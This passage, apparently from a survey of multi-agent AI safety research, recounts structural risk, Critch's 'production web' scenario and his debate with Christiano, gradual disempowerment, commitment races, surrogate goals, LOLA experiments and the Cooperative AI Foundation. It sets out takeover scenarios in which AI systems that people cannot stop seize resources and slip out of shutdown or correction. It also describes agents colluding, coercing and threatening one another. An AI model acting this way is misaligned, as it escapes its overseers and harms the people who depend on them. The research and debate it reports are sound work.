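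They classed a harm as an accident or misuse if it would have been much less likely had one person or system behaved differently, and as structural if changing one party's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compared structural harm to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Their historical example was Europe's railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, this helped turn defensive decisions into a general war, though historians still debate how much the railways mattered. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, so someone looking only for malfunction or misuse would have missed the danger. AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If better data analysis let one state find another's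 hidden missiles, the second state might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also reinterpreted the 2018 Uber crash. The car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

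Structural risk is broader than multi-agent risk. It includes privacy erosion, monopoly and job losses, none of which requires two AI systems to interact. Nearly every disaster has some structural cause, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 follow-up, conceded that a category for risks where such causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. The word "structural" can also affect who gets blamed. In a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people do blame Boeing for the "accidents" of its 737 MAX, while "structural" suggests that no particular person or company was at fault.

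### Four kinds of delegation

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted more social scientists to work on AI policy. Critch and Krueger wrote for AI researchers. Their *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* turned a similar concern into a technical agenda with 29 research directions. ARCHES described every use of AI as delegation from people to AI systems, and classified uses by the number of people and the number of AI systems involved.

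| Delegation | Example | Research directions |
|---|---|---|
| One person to one system | A traveller asks an assistant to book a flight | 12 |
| One person to many systems | A firm runs a team of coding agents | 8 |
| Many people to one system | Several hospitals govern one diagnostic system | 5 |
| Many people to many systems | Rival firms' agents draw on a shared reserve | 4 |

An institution counts as one person here if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one. Critch and Krueger left open how united that has to be. For each kind of delegation, they asked whether people can understand what the systems will do, tell them what to do, and regain control if that fails. Having these abilities in one kind of delegation does not guarantee having them in another. A firm may be able to understand, instruct and switch off its own agent, but not another party's agent working alongside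 it.

They argued that the first case would not last, a claim they called the multiplicity thesis. Suppose a team learns to delegate effectively to one powerful system. Outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and the team's own members may disagree about how to use it. The team can also make money by selling copies, and other laboratories will want to reproduce it. The first two pressures add people and the other two add systems, so a method that is safe for one person and one system is soon used among many people and many systems.

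Critch and Krueger were mainly concerned with what they called prepotent AI, meaning AI that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop. They did not assume that it would be a single system or that one team would build it. In one of their scenarios, group A runs a system that manages machine-learning work online but lacks a crucial ability, and group B publishes an algorithm that provides that ability. A's system finds the algorithm, adopts it and becomes unstoppable. Neither group built an unstoppable system, and each could have tested its own product thoroughly without finding the danger.

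Critch and Krueger also gave the case against early technical work. Once people have reliable AI systems, they may be able to coordinate by ordinary political means. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and an informal community of engineers has managed the internet's basic protocols. In favor of early work, Critch and Krueger cited the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attributed to trading programs owned by competing firms, and the First World War, when armies' tactics lagged behind their weapons. They made a value judgement that researchers should prepare before the world becomes unstable, without trying to settle which precedent was better.

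### An audit of the earlier agendas

Critch and Krueger compared their agenda with five earlier ones: Soares and Fallenstein's, Russell and colleagues', Amodei and colleagues', a 2016 agenda on advanced machine learning, and a 2018 agenda on learning what users want from their feedback. They reported that no technical agenda they knew of discussed existential risk explicitly and at length, and that most technical work on catastrophic AI risk had concentrated on one person and one system.

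The three older agendas support this second finding. Critch and Krueger also explained why researchers might have chosen to focus on one person and one system. That case is the simplest to think about, and it is still unsolved in many areas. It can also seem to cover everything, because after any catastrophe one can say that the AI "did not do what humans would have wanted". This is true of a disaster caused by many systems, but it does not help anyone find the cause.

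In a 2021 discussion, Critch predicted that researchers concerned with existential risk would keep neglecting the many-to-many case for at least three to five years, partly because leading alignment researchers doubted the value of the work he proposed. His forecast was fair, since the standard classification of multi-agent risks appeared almost four years later and Google DeepMind's call for proposals came after five. Critch and Krueger's own agenda also devoted only four of its 29 directions to this case, fewer than to any other.

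Ngo separated the arguments in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most tasks. Four of the claims concern training. Ngo claimed that training many AIs together is one of the most likely ways to reach AGI, because competition and cooperation helped human intelligence evolve. Ngo also considered it one of the most dangerous ways, because competition may have taught people to deceive and seek power. The other two claims are that standard safety methods will not work in such training and that some new methods become possible.

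The other four claims concern deployment. The first AGIs will enter a world that already has many AIs nearly as capable. The AGIs' owners will copy them and run them as collectives. A lack of coordination between AGIs is a major source of existential risk. Conflict between them could also cause suffering on a large scale, as Clifton's agenda had argued.

Ngo did not believe that all eight claims were true as stated. In particular, nobody had yet given him a compelling explanation of how interactions among many *aligned* AIs could cause a catastrophe. Readers found the flash crash a weak example, and one suggested using the occasions when states had nearly started a nuclear war instead. Another reader denied that AI safety had ever had a single-AGI paradigm, since people had long discussed multipolar outcomes. This reader thought the deployment claims were good reasons for governance researchers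 to study many AIs, but not for alignment researchers to change their work. Ngo replied that someone could be confident in one AI system and still not know whether a thousand copies working together would be safe. The exchange helps explain why the subject was neglected even though people talked about it, since many thought it was somebody else's job.

### The production web

Critch had summarized the case for many-to-many research in November 2020 without describing how anyone would die. Critch filled this gap on 31 March 2021 with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Its main story, about a "production web" of automated companies, depends on these premises:

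1. AI tools come to do the work of managers and engineers faster and more cheaply than people can.
2. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind, so every company is under pressure to automate.
3. The automated companies trade with one another until, as a group, they can operate without anything from outside.
4. Each company in effect maximizes production, because its software learned from business practices that were productive.
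5. People cannot follow what the companies are doing, and cheap goods make it hard to prove harm in court.
6. By the time people agree that the companies are dangerous, they depend on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down.
7. The companies use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Humanity then dies out, although no single company, person or AI system was the main cause.

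Critch told the story several ways to show how little the details matter. In one version, companies automate management first, and in another they start with engineering. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules loosen them because lax countries are growing faster. He called such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning it tends toward the same result whichever agents carry out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's plan than to keep one member away.

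Fixing or closing one company would therefore not help, because another would take its place. Critch recommended both giving each system strong preferences against harming people and reducing the competitive pressure through better rules and agreements. One reader argued that this pressure could be much weaker than the story requires, because large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers may resist automation.

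### What Critch and Christiano disagreed about

Paul Christiano, who had helped to write *Concrete Problems* and the debate proposal, objected in the discussion below the post. He accepted that competition would make companies automate and invest, but argued that it would not determine what they did with the proceeds. A company whose AI is aligned with its shareholders can be just as fast and automated as its rivals, and still hand over the profits when the shareholders ask. If things were going wrong, its AI chief executive would explain the danger to the board. If oxygen ran short, the company would work as hard to secure oxygen as electricity. Christiano concluded that the machines in the story were simply misaligned.

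Christiano also thought that caring for people would cost a company very little. He estimated that if one owner saved 95 percent of income and everyone else saved 99 percent, the first owner's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the owner's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, and the share falls by less, just under a third.

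Critch answered that the board would already have given up its chance to hear the warning. At first the AI chief executive checks in regularly, but this slows the company down, so the board tells it to stop. It may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to proceed. Every board wishes that all the others would stop, but they cannot reach an agreement, and antitrust law may prevent one, so all the boards lose control through steps they approved.

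Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned that small shortfalls add up. A system that keeps 99.99 percent of its alignment at each of a million steps ends with practically none, assuming nobody restores what was lost. Christiano expected aligned systems to report the problem while owners could still correct it. He considered it a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants.

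Christiano and Critch therefore disagreed about the fourth premise, that companies would end up pursuing production at their owners' expense even if developers had largely solved how to align one system with one principal. Part of the disagreement was over the word "aligned", but the substantive part was over how much sacrifice it would take to preserve human values. Christiano thought it would take little unless alignment itself proved difficult. Critch expected it to take a lot, because owners who want to preserve those values must also reach agreements with their rivals.

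The example of the two firms with a shared reserve shows that Critch's mechanism is possible, but it does not show that such losses would continue until people died. Unlike those firms, the boards Christiano describes would have years to notice the problem and bargain.

Others in the discussion mostly sided with Christiano. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suggested that people with aligned AIs could ask them to design more cooperative AIs. Carl Shulman, a co-author of the race model, pointed out that a handful of governments control most of the world's economy and AI industry. These governments would have the power and the motive to force a slowdown if their AI advisers honestly told them they were about to die. Shulman thought that aligning each system reasonably well with its principal would remove most of the risk. Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that competing cultures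 would give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by one power.

One participant described how honest advice could fail. In this scenario, two states let AI systems make military threats on their behalf. The systems sincerely believe the threats will deter the other side, but they bargain badly, and a war starts too fast for people to stop it. Shulman replied that a system trusted with nuclear weapons should at least be able to forecast that danger. Both positions depend on assumptions about how competent the systems will be when people hand over control.

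Critch and Christiano disagreed about what new researchers should work on. Critch wanted more of them to study bargaining and cooperation, because companies had their own reasons to make their products obey. Christiano thought work on aligning individual systems would still achieve more. They agreed that progress on either problem would make the story less likely.

### Gradual disempowerment

Krueger returned to the subject as a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper explains why institutions might stop serving people even if no AI system tries to seize power. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI takes over those roles, that need disappears, along with much of the pressure that kept institutions responsive. People could still vote and choose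 what to buy, but their choices would have less influence.

For example, suppose a government raises 70 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A policy that halves wages costs it 35 percent of its revenue, so it has a strong reason to avoid the policy. If taxes on wages provide only 10 percent, the same policy costs it 5 percent. Workers have lost most of their leverage, even though nobody has changed the constitution or disobeyed an order. Kulveit and colleagues added that losses in one area can speed up losses in another, as when companies that no longer need workers lobby the state or shape public opinion. They argued that people's loss of influence could become permanent.

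This version is harder to answer with Christiano's example of a loyal chief executive. Christiano had asked why an aligned company would abandon its shareholders. But a worker who owns no shares is not one of the company's principals, so the company can ignore that worker without any failure of alignment.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, nevertheless doubted in a 2025 reply that people would lose control in this way if developers could easily align each system with its designers' intentions, and he referred back to Kosoy and Christiano. He worried more that some people would use AI to seize power from others. Kulveit complained in a follow-up essay that many critics relied on the state to restrain the economy and, when asked about the state, relied on some other institution that was itself losing its need for people. That is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that the other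 institution will keep working, but it does not show that all of them would fail together.

By 2026 the claim that harm can come from the arrangement of AI systems, and not only from one faulty system, had become common. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. Gerrit Großmann argued more broadly in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that aligned systems can form a harmful collective, and that even an aligned collective can do harm once it interacts with people, institutions and changing incentives. He concluded that technical alignment must be combined with political and institutional measures.

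Großmann also objected to inferring misalignment from a bad result. If every disaster counts as proof that the systems were misaligned, the claim that aligned systems are safe can never be proven false. He proposed judging a system against a target set beforehand. For the production web, that means establishing what each board wants before the competition begins. If a board wanted speed above all and got it, its AI was aligned, and the disaster came from the competition between boards. If the board also wanted to keep control of the company, its AI was misaligned, and Christiano was right about the cause.

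## From conflict between AI systems to cooperative AI

The companies in Critch's production web harm people only as a side effect of competing for business. Another group of researchers worried about AI systems that would harm people deliberately, to win concessions from one another. Around 2020, their work came together with a line of experiments by machine-learning researchers on when selfish learning programs cooperate.

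### Why threats became a concern

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group formerly named the Foundational Research Institute, tries to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. It calls the danger of such suffering "s-risk". It thinks some of the largest s-risks, considering both severity and probability, are those in which agents cause suffering on purpose.

A threat works best against whatever the target most wants to protect. Someone who wants concessions from an AI system that cares about people can threaten to hurt people. The system loses resources if it gives in, but if it refuses and the other side carries out the threat, people suffer the harm the threatener thought the system would mind most. Aligning a system with human values therefore does not remove this danger, and may even give others a reason to threaten it.

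The Center lists five things that could lead intelligent agents into conflict:

- Neither side knows how strong or determined the other is, and each gains by exaggerating.
- The sides cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement.
- One side mistakes an innocent act for an attack. In 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system falsely reported a missile launch, and the officer Stanislav Petrov had to decide whether to believe it.
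- Both sides commit themselves to demands that are incompatible.
- One side does not care about finding an agreement, or values harming the other for its own sake.

Only the last of these is clearly a failure of alignment, since the other four can arise between systems that serve their principals faithfully. On the last, the Center points out that spite and vengefulness may have been advantageous in human evolution, and that training many AI systems in competition could create similar pressures, though it treats this as an open question.

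The Center acknowledges that some smart people disagree about how likely such conflicts are. Skeptics argue that fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared, so clever agents should find a deal.

### What Clifton's agenda asked for

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) explained why the Center doubted that argument and described the research the Center wanted. The agenda concerns AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It defines cooperation failures as potentially catastrophic losses from inefficient interactions among actors who have such AI. These failures can occur among people using powerful but narrow tools as well as among independent agents.

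Clifton drew on political scientists' theories of why rational states go to war. Suppose two countries claim a territory that can't be divided and is worth 100 to each. Both think the first has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, in which each side would suffer losses worth 20. Fighting is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the second. If they instead hold a lottery for the territory with the same odds, their expected values are 60 and 40, so both do better than by fighting.

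Two obstacles remain. The loser of the lottery has to hand over the territory, so each side must trust the other to honour the result. The two sides may also disagree about who would win a war. If the first country thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning and the second thinks it has a 70 percent chance, they value fighting at 40 and 50. These add up to 90, so a division of the territory's value of 100 could still satisfy both. But if each side would lose only 10 by fighting, instead of 20, they value it at 50 and 60, and no division of 100 can satisfy both.

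Advanced AI might make both obstacles smaller or larger. Clifton expected it to change how well agents can make credible commitments, alter themselves or build successors, and predict one another. In the agenda, he called for experiments with existing learning programs and for research on these changes, bargaining methods that avoid conflict, and how people behave when AI systems negotiate for them. He also asked how to extend program equilibrium to more than two players and to programs that can read only part of each other's code.

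Clifton's agenda left open the older argument about whether a singleton, meaning one dominant actor, would be safer. Clifton accepted that a singleton would at first sight mean less conflict, but scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distributions of power are safest.

### Two commitments that cannot both succeed

Suppose two agents have to divide a prize worth 100. Before they meet, each can bind itself to demand 70 and to carry out a very damaging threat if the other refuses. An agent that stays flexible will accept 30 if the other has bound itself.

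| | B stays flexible | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **A commits** | 70, 30 | −150, −150 |

These payoffs are a rescaled version of those Clifton gives for Chicken, the game in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. Similarly, if A sees that B has already committed, A does best to accept 30. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, perhaps before checking what the other has done. If both commit at once, their demands add up to 140 and each loses 150. Clifton discusses this danger under the name "commitment race".

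Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B will commit. Staying flexible is worth 50(1 − q) + 30q, or 50 − 20q. Committing is worth 70(1 − q) − 150q, or 70 − 220q, which is better whenever q is below 10 percent. If each agent puts the probability at 5 percent, each expects 59 from committing and 49 from flexibility. Both then commit, and the disaster is certain. Each agent calculated correctly and obeyed its principal, but underestimated the chance that the other would commit.

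When the agents can observe each other, an agent that sees its rival's commitment will not make a conflicting one, but each agent is also more tempted to commit because its rival can see the commitment. Clifton wanted to know when the first effect outweighs the second.

One possible remedy is for each agent to bind itself to carry out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each agent commits with probability 10 percent and expects a payoff of 48, so any split that gives both more than 48 is an improvement. However, if A insists on a split that gives A 51 and B insists on one that gives B 51, the demands total 102 and the disaster happens anyway. Clifton called the single-offer version brittle and suggested that agents might commit to a whole bargaining procedure, such as taking turns to make offers.

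### Surrogate goals

At the Center, Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann developed a different idea, which aims to make failed threats harmless. The target of a threat adopts an extra goal that does not matter, such as preventing anyone from pressing a certain harmless button. It then responds to threats against this surrogate goal exactly as it would to threats against the things it cares about.

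In Clifton's example, a target that gives in loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and the target loses 10 while the threatener loses 2. A threatener that presses the button loses only 1.9 and does the target no real harm. Suppose the target refuses one threat in five.

| Threat against | Threatener's average gain | Target's average loss |
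|---|---|---|
| The real goal | 3.60 | 6 |
| The surrogate goal | 3.62 | 4 |

The threatener slightly prefers to threaten the button, and the target's average loss falls by a third. The target still pays whenever it gives in, so a surrogate goal protects it against threats that are carried out but not against extortion.

The target must also give in to threats against the button as readily as it gave in to threats against its real goal. If it cared less about the button and refused half the time, the threatener would earn only 1.55 on average and would go back to threatening the real goal. The target therefore has to convince others that it would sacrifice real resources for a worthless button, which is difficult for an AI system whose goals nobody can inspect directly. Clifton also warned that the target might adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, then a third, and end up giving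 away more than it would have with one.

Oesterheld later generalized the idea to safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to a game that are certain to leave every player at least as well off, given how the players would behave by default. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, an agent can recognize such a change without estimating how likely any future encounter is, but the method depends on the agents being transparent to one another.

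### Apples and wolves

Machine-learning researchers approached cooperation through experiments. Their best-known successes with more than one player had been in games such as Go and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied games in which the players' interests only partly conflict.

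They started from the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the shared reserve of computing time, and objected that real agents cannot just choose to "restrain" or "take". An agent has to learn a whole course of behaviour, and cooperative behaviour may be easier or harder to learn than the alternative. To define a sequential social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues compared the long-run scores of cooperative and uncooperative behaviour. R is the score when both agents cooperate and P when neither does. When only one cooperates, it scores S and the other scores T. The game is a social dilemma if

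R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

An agent may defect out of greed if T > R and out of fear if P > S. Both motives are present in the shared reserve, where R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4.

In the game Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth one point and grows back after a while. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a set time. Firing earns no points, so its only use is to remove competition for the apples. Each player was a neural network that learned by trial and error over 40 million steps and treated its rival as part of the environment. Players fired more when apples were scarce than when they were plentiful, and more when hits removed a rival for a long time.

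In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when this distance or the extra reward was greater. They learned either to meet first and then hunt, or to have one wolf find the prey and wait for the other.

When Leibo and colleagues enlarged the neural networks, players became more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. They argued that a larger network made the harder behaviour in each game easier to learn. In Gathering, aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

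The agents were tiny networks in simple worlds, so the results do not predict how much advanced systems will cooperate. But they are a counterexample to the idea that more capable agents naturally cooperate more. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also defected more readily in both games.

### Learning that takes account of the other's learning

Leibo's agents each learned as though the others were just part of the environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method in which each agent takes into account that the others are learning too.

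Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that determine how two agents behave, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected reward. An ordinary or "naive" learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁ as if θ₂ were fixed. But agent 2 is learning too, and takes a small step Δθ₂ in whichever direction raises its own reward. A LOLA learner therefore tries to raise its expected reward after that step, which is approximately

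V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

The step Δθ₂ depends on how agent 1 behaves, so agent 1 can influence what agent 2 learns. For example, if agent 1 reciprocates both cooperation and defection, agent 2 earns more by cooperating, so its next step moves it toward cooperation.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.98. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

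In a further test, they paired learners of different kinds. The table gives average rewards per round, with A's first.

| | B learns naively | B uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **A learns naively** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **A uses LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

Whatever B does, A earns more with LOLA, and the pair does best if both use it. A selfish choice of learning method therefore leads to a good joint outcome, unlike a selfish choice about the shared reserve. A more elaborate learner that expected its opponent to use LOLA gained nothing extra. But a LOLA learner does better than a naive opponent because it shapes the opponent's learning to its own advantage, and Foerster and colleagues described LOLA as a way to exploit naive learners.

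"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also tested LOLA in a harder game with red and blue coins, one colour for each player. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Taking a coin of one's own colour therefore adds 1 to the pair's total, and taking one of the other colour subtracts 1. Naive learners took both colours equally often, so the pair gained nothing on average. LOLA learners took their own colour about 80 percent of the time, for an average joint gain of 0.6 per coin. These learners had access to the other agent's parameters, which rival companies would be unlikely to share. When the agents had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, they took their own colour about 60 percent of the time, and the joint gain fell to 0.2 per coin.

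### Agents with different ideas of fairness

In the agenda, Clifton had cited both experiments and asked how such methods would work between agents with private information. The Center then found a problem that doesn't appear in the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome. Real negotiations often have several, and the parties disagree about which is fair.

Suppose two agents can share 100 hours on a machine. A earns 3 an hour, B earns 1 an hour, and neither earns anything without an agreement. Clifton lists several standard principles for choosing an outcome, and three of them lead to different divisions of the hours.

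| Principle | Hours for A | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total gain | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| Largest product of gains | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| Equal gains | 25 | 75 | 75 |

If A's developer trained it to insist on the largest product and B's developer trained it to insist on equal gains, A will demand 50 hours and B will demand 75. These demands add up to 125 hours, so both agents may end up with nothing, even though each follows a respectable principle.

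The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a working paper by Stastny and colleagues that tested LOLA on a game in which two players want to attend the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. When the researchers paired agents from separate training runs, as if different companies had built them, the agents often reached outcomes worse for both than some available alternative. Agents paired this way in the repeated prisoner's dilemma did not have this problem.

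Stastny and colleagues proposed that each agent learn a policy for each of several fairness principles and use a common procedure to choose among them. This only partly solves the problem, because developers still have to agree on the procedure. The Center has also looked at how developers could agree on common bargaining standards. People would then resolve the disagreement before their agents meet, although a company might hold out for the standard that favours its own agent.

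### *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., December 2020) gave the subject a name and a general framework. Allan Dafoe, who had helped introduce the structural perspective on AI risk, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His seven coauthors worked at DeepMind, and two of them, Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, had helped run the apple and wolf experiments. The paper's first draft dates from August 2019, so the group was writing at about the same time as Clifton. They mentioned ARCHES as a recent agenda from the safety community that partly emphasized cooperation.

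Dafoe and colleagues defined cooperative AI as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They called alignment a "vertical" problem because one party's preferences take priority over the other's. Cooperative AI mainly addresses "horizontal" problems, in which every party's preferences count. It takes those preferences as given, so ensuring that an agent has the right goals is largely a separate task.

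They grouped the necessary abilities under four headings, which they illustrated with self-driving cars:

- **Understanding:** a car has to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.
- **Communication:** it has to interpret a police officer's wave, or warn the cars behind it about debris.
- **Commitment:** a driver may make room for a car that is crossing several lanes, but only if that car can commit to moving on.
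- **Institutions:** congestion charges or a navigation app could give drivers better results than they get by choosing routes separately.

If A promises unconditionally to limit its use of the shared reserve, B still gains by taking from it. A promise to limit its use only if B does the same, like the one built into FairBot, solves the dilemma but is usually harder to make credible.

They also used keywords to make a rough estimate of how much their own field had concentrated on pure conflict. About 10 to 15 percent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics and 4 percent in other multi-agent research. They acknowledged that they drew on that older research, including the contract net and social laws, and argued that recent progress in machine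 learning made it a good time to return to cooperation.

Dafoe and colleagues prepared the paper for the *Cooperative AI* workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop's call for papers included agent societies, trust and reputation, all familiar subjects in the older field.

A shorter article in *Nature* followed on 4 May 2021, written by Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Kate Larson and Graepel, according to the University of Waterloo. In the opening, reprinted in the Living Library's *Cooperative AI*, they complained that AI research had long been "steeped in a kind of methodological individualism". They called for more research on cooperative games, social norms and tools that help people cooperate. Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, summarized the article for safety researchers in the Alignment Newsletter.

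### The foundation and its funder

The article also announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation. In 2021 the foundation reported an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. According to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry, the funder was created in 2019 and took that name in July 2022. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures, and the foundation confirms the $15 million under that name. By comparison, the two grants for work on interacting systems in 2015 totaled $400,000.

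The foundation connects the two lines of research more clearly than any paper does. According to the EA Forum, its funder, Macroscopic Ventures, aims to reduce existential risks from conflict, among other things, and has also supported the Center on Long-Term Risk. Jesse Clifton works for the funder and is one of the foundation's six trustees. The others are Dafoe, Graepel, Hadfield, Horvitz and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Leibo and Foerster are advisers. The first list of prospective trustees also included Dario Amodei, lead author of *Concrete Problems*, who is not a current trustee.

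The Cooperative AI Foundation lists 11 staff on its website and works mainly through grants, fellowships, workshops and contests. It gave its first major grant, of $500,000, to a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. Vincent Conitzer leads the laboratory, which develops game theory for advanced AI agents. The foundation's funder promised the laboratory another $3 million.

### Can cooperation research do harm?

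The skills that help agents cooperate can also help them harm others, an objection that Dafoe and colleagues discussed at length in 2020. Agents may cooperate at the expense of outsiders, as sellers do when they fix prices. An agent that understands what another needs also understands its weaknesses, and an agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Teaching agents only to cooperate is also hard, because groups often sustain cooperation through punishment and may learn it by competing with other groups.

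They nevertheless proposed that large, widespread gains in cooperative skill would usually benefit people overall, and gave three reasons. By definition, cooperation helps those who take part, while harm to others is a secondary effect. When everyone gets better at coercion, the gains largely cancel out, as when two chess players both train. And in biological and human history, large cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

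The first reason depends heavily on who gets better at cooperating. In the earlier pricing example, the customers lose more than the two sellers gain, so people as a whole are worse off if only the sellers improve. If customers become equally good at cooperating, they might negotiate as a group and recover some of the loss.

The second reason is weaker. Dafoe and colleagues cited nuclear weapons, which have made the states that own them more careful with one another. But when two agents divide the prize worth 100, their powers to commit do not cancel out. Giving both agents that power makes it possible for each to lose 150. Clifton had acknowledged that research on credible commitment could make threats more common and more effective.

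A more practical response is to favour skills that help cooperation more than coercion. Dafoe and colleagues suggested that contracts that require everyone's consent may be safer than commitments one party can make alone. Under such a contract, neither agent could bind itself to demand 70 unless the other agreed. The Cooperative AI Foundation calls this approach differential progress and says it wants to fund cooperative abilities ahead of those that also serve deception or manipulation.

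The Cooperative AI Foundation takes the same approach to a broader worry, that research on cooperation will simply make AI systems more capable. It concedes that greater general intelligence makes a system with the wrong goals more dangerous. It also asks whether others would do a piece of work anyway, which should steer its money away from products that companies already have reason to build. The approach depends on being able to tell the two kinds of ability apart. The foundation has funded Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to develop ways of measuring coercive abilities and modelling their risks. The need for such a project suggests that the distinction was still hard to apply.

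Other critics think the research is unnecessary because people with aligned AI assistants could solve these problems later. Kosoy had made a similar suggestion about the production web. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that such assistants would help, but replies that alignment might fail before anyone has them, and that competition might leave no time to use them. Aligned systems with different owners would also have to bargain over the design of their successors, and they could already be bargaining badly by the time the assistants can help. These replies justify doing some of the research early, but not giving it any particular share of safety funding.

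### The programme in 2026

Since its founding, the Cooperative AI Foundation has paid more attention to testing and governance. Its *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024) recommended that safety tests include several interacting agents, that AI agents carry identification, and that developers train them both to cooperate and to avoid collusion and coercion. The foundation also ran a contest that year with Google DeepMind and several universities to study cooperation among language-model agents.

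In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) gave the terms of the new research fund. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organization, and ARIA is a British government research agency. The foundation wanted proposals on four subjects: realistic test environments; the behaviour of large networks of agents; systems for identity, reputation and commitment; and ways to monitor and control groups of agents already in use. Researchers could apply for up to $300,000 or, in a higher tier, up to $1 million, and the foundation expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026.

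Most of this would help people observe, test or restrain groups of agents. Little of it involves teaching agents to cooperate, which carries more risk of giving them new ways to collude or coerce. The foundation expects market forces to solve some of the problems and wants to fund work on those that companies will neglect.

When Google DeepMind introduced the fund, it said it had focused on individual models for the past decade. However, seven of its researchers had helped write *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* more than five years earlier. In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation appointed its first chief executive and published a memo on principles and thresholds for governing multi-agent AI.

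## Multi-agent risk becomes a category of its own

The 2020 agendas listed topics for researchers to study, but a safety team that wanted to know what could go wrong when its agents interacted with others still had to gather the risks from documents that used different terms. The Cooperative AI Foundation set out to put those risks in a single list.

### A talk to safety researchers

Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, described the project on 9 December 2023 at a workshop for AI safety researchers. The organizers had asked for solutions, and Hammond joked about having missed the memo and brought a long list of risks. He argued as follows:

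1. Advanced multi-agent systems are coming soon, including in high-stakes situations.
2. They create risks of a different kind from those of a single agent.
3. Researchers are doing too little about these risks, although there are many ways to make progress.

The second step matters most because, if many agents only multiplied the risks of one, safety researchers could keep studying single agents and expect their results to apply to groups.

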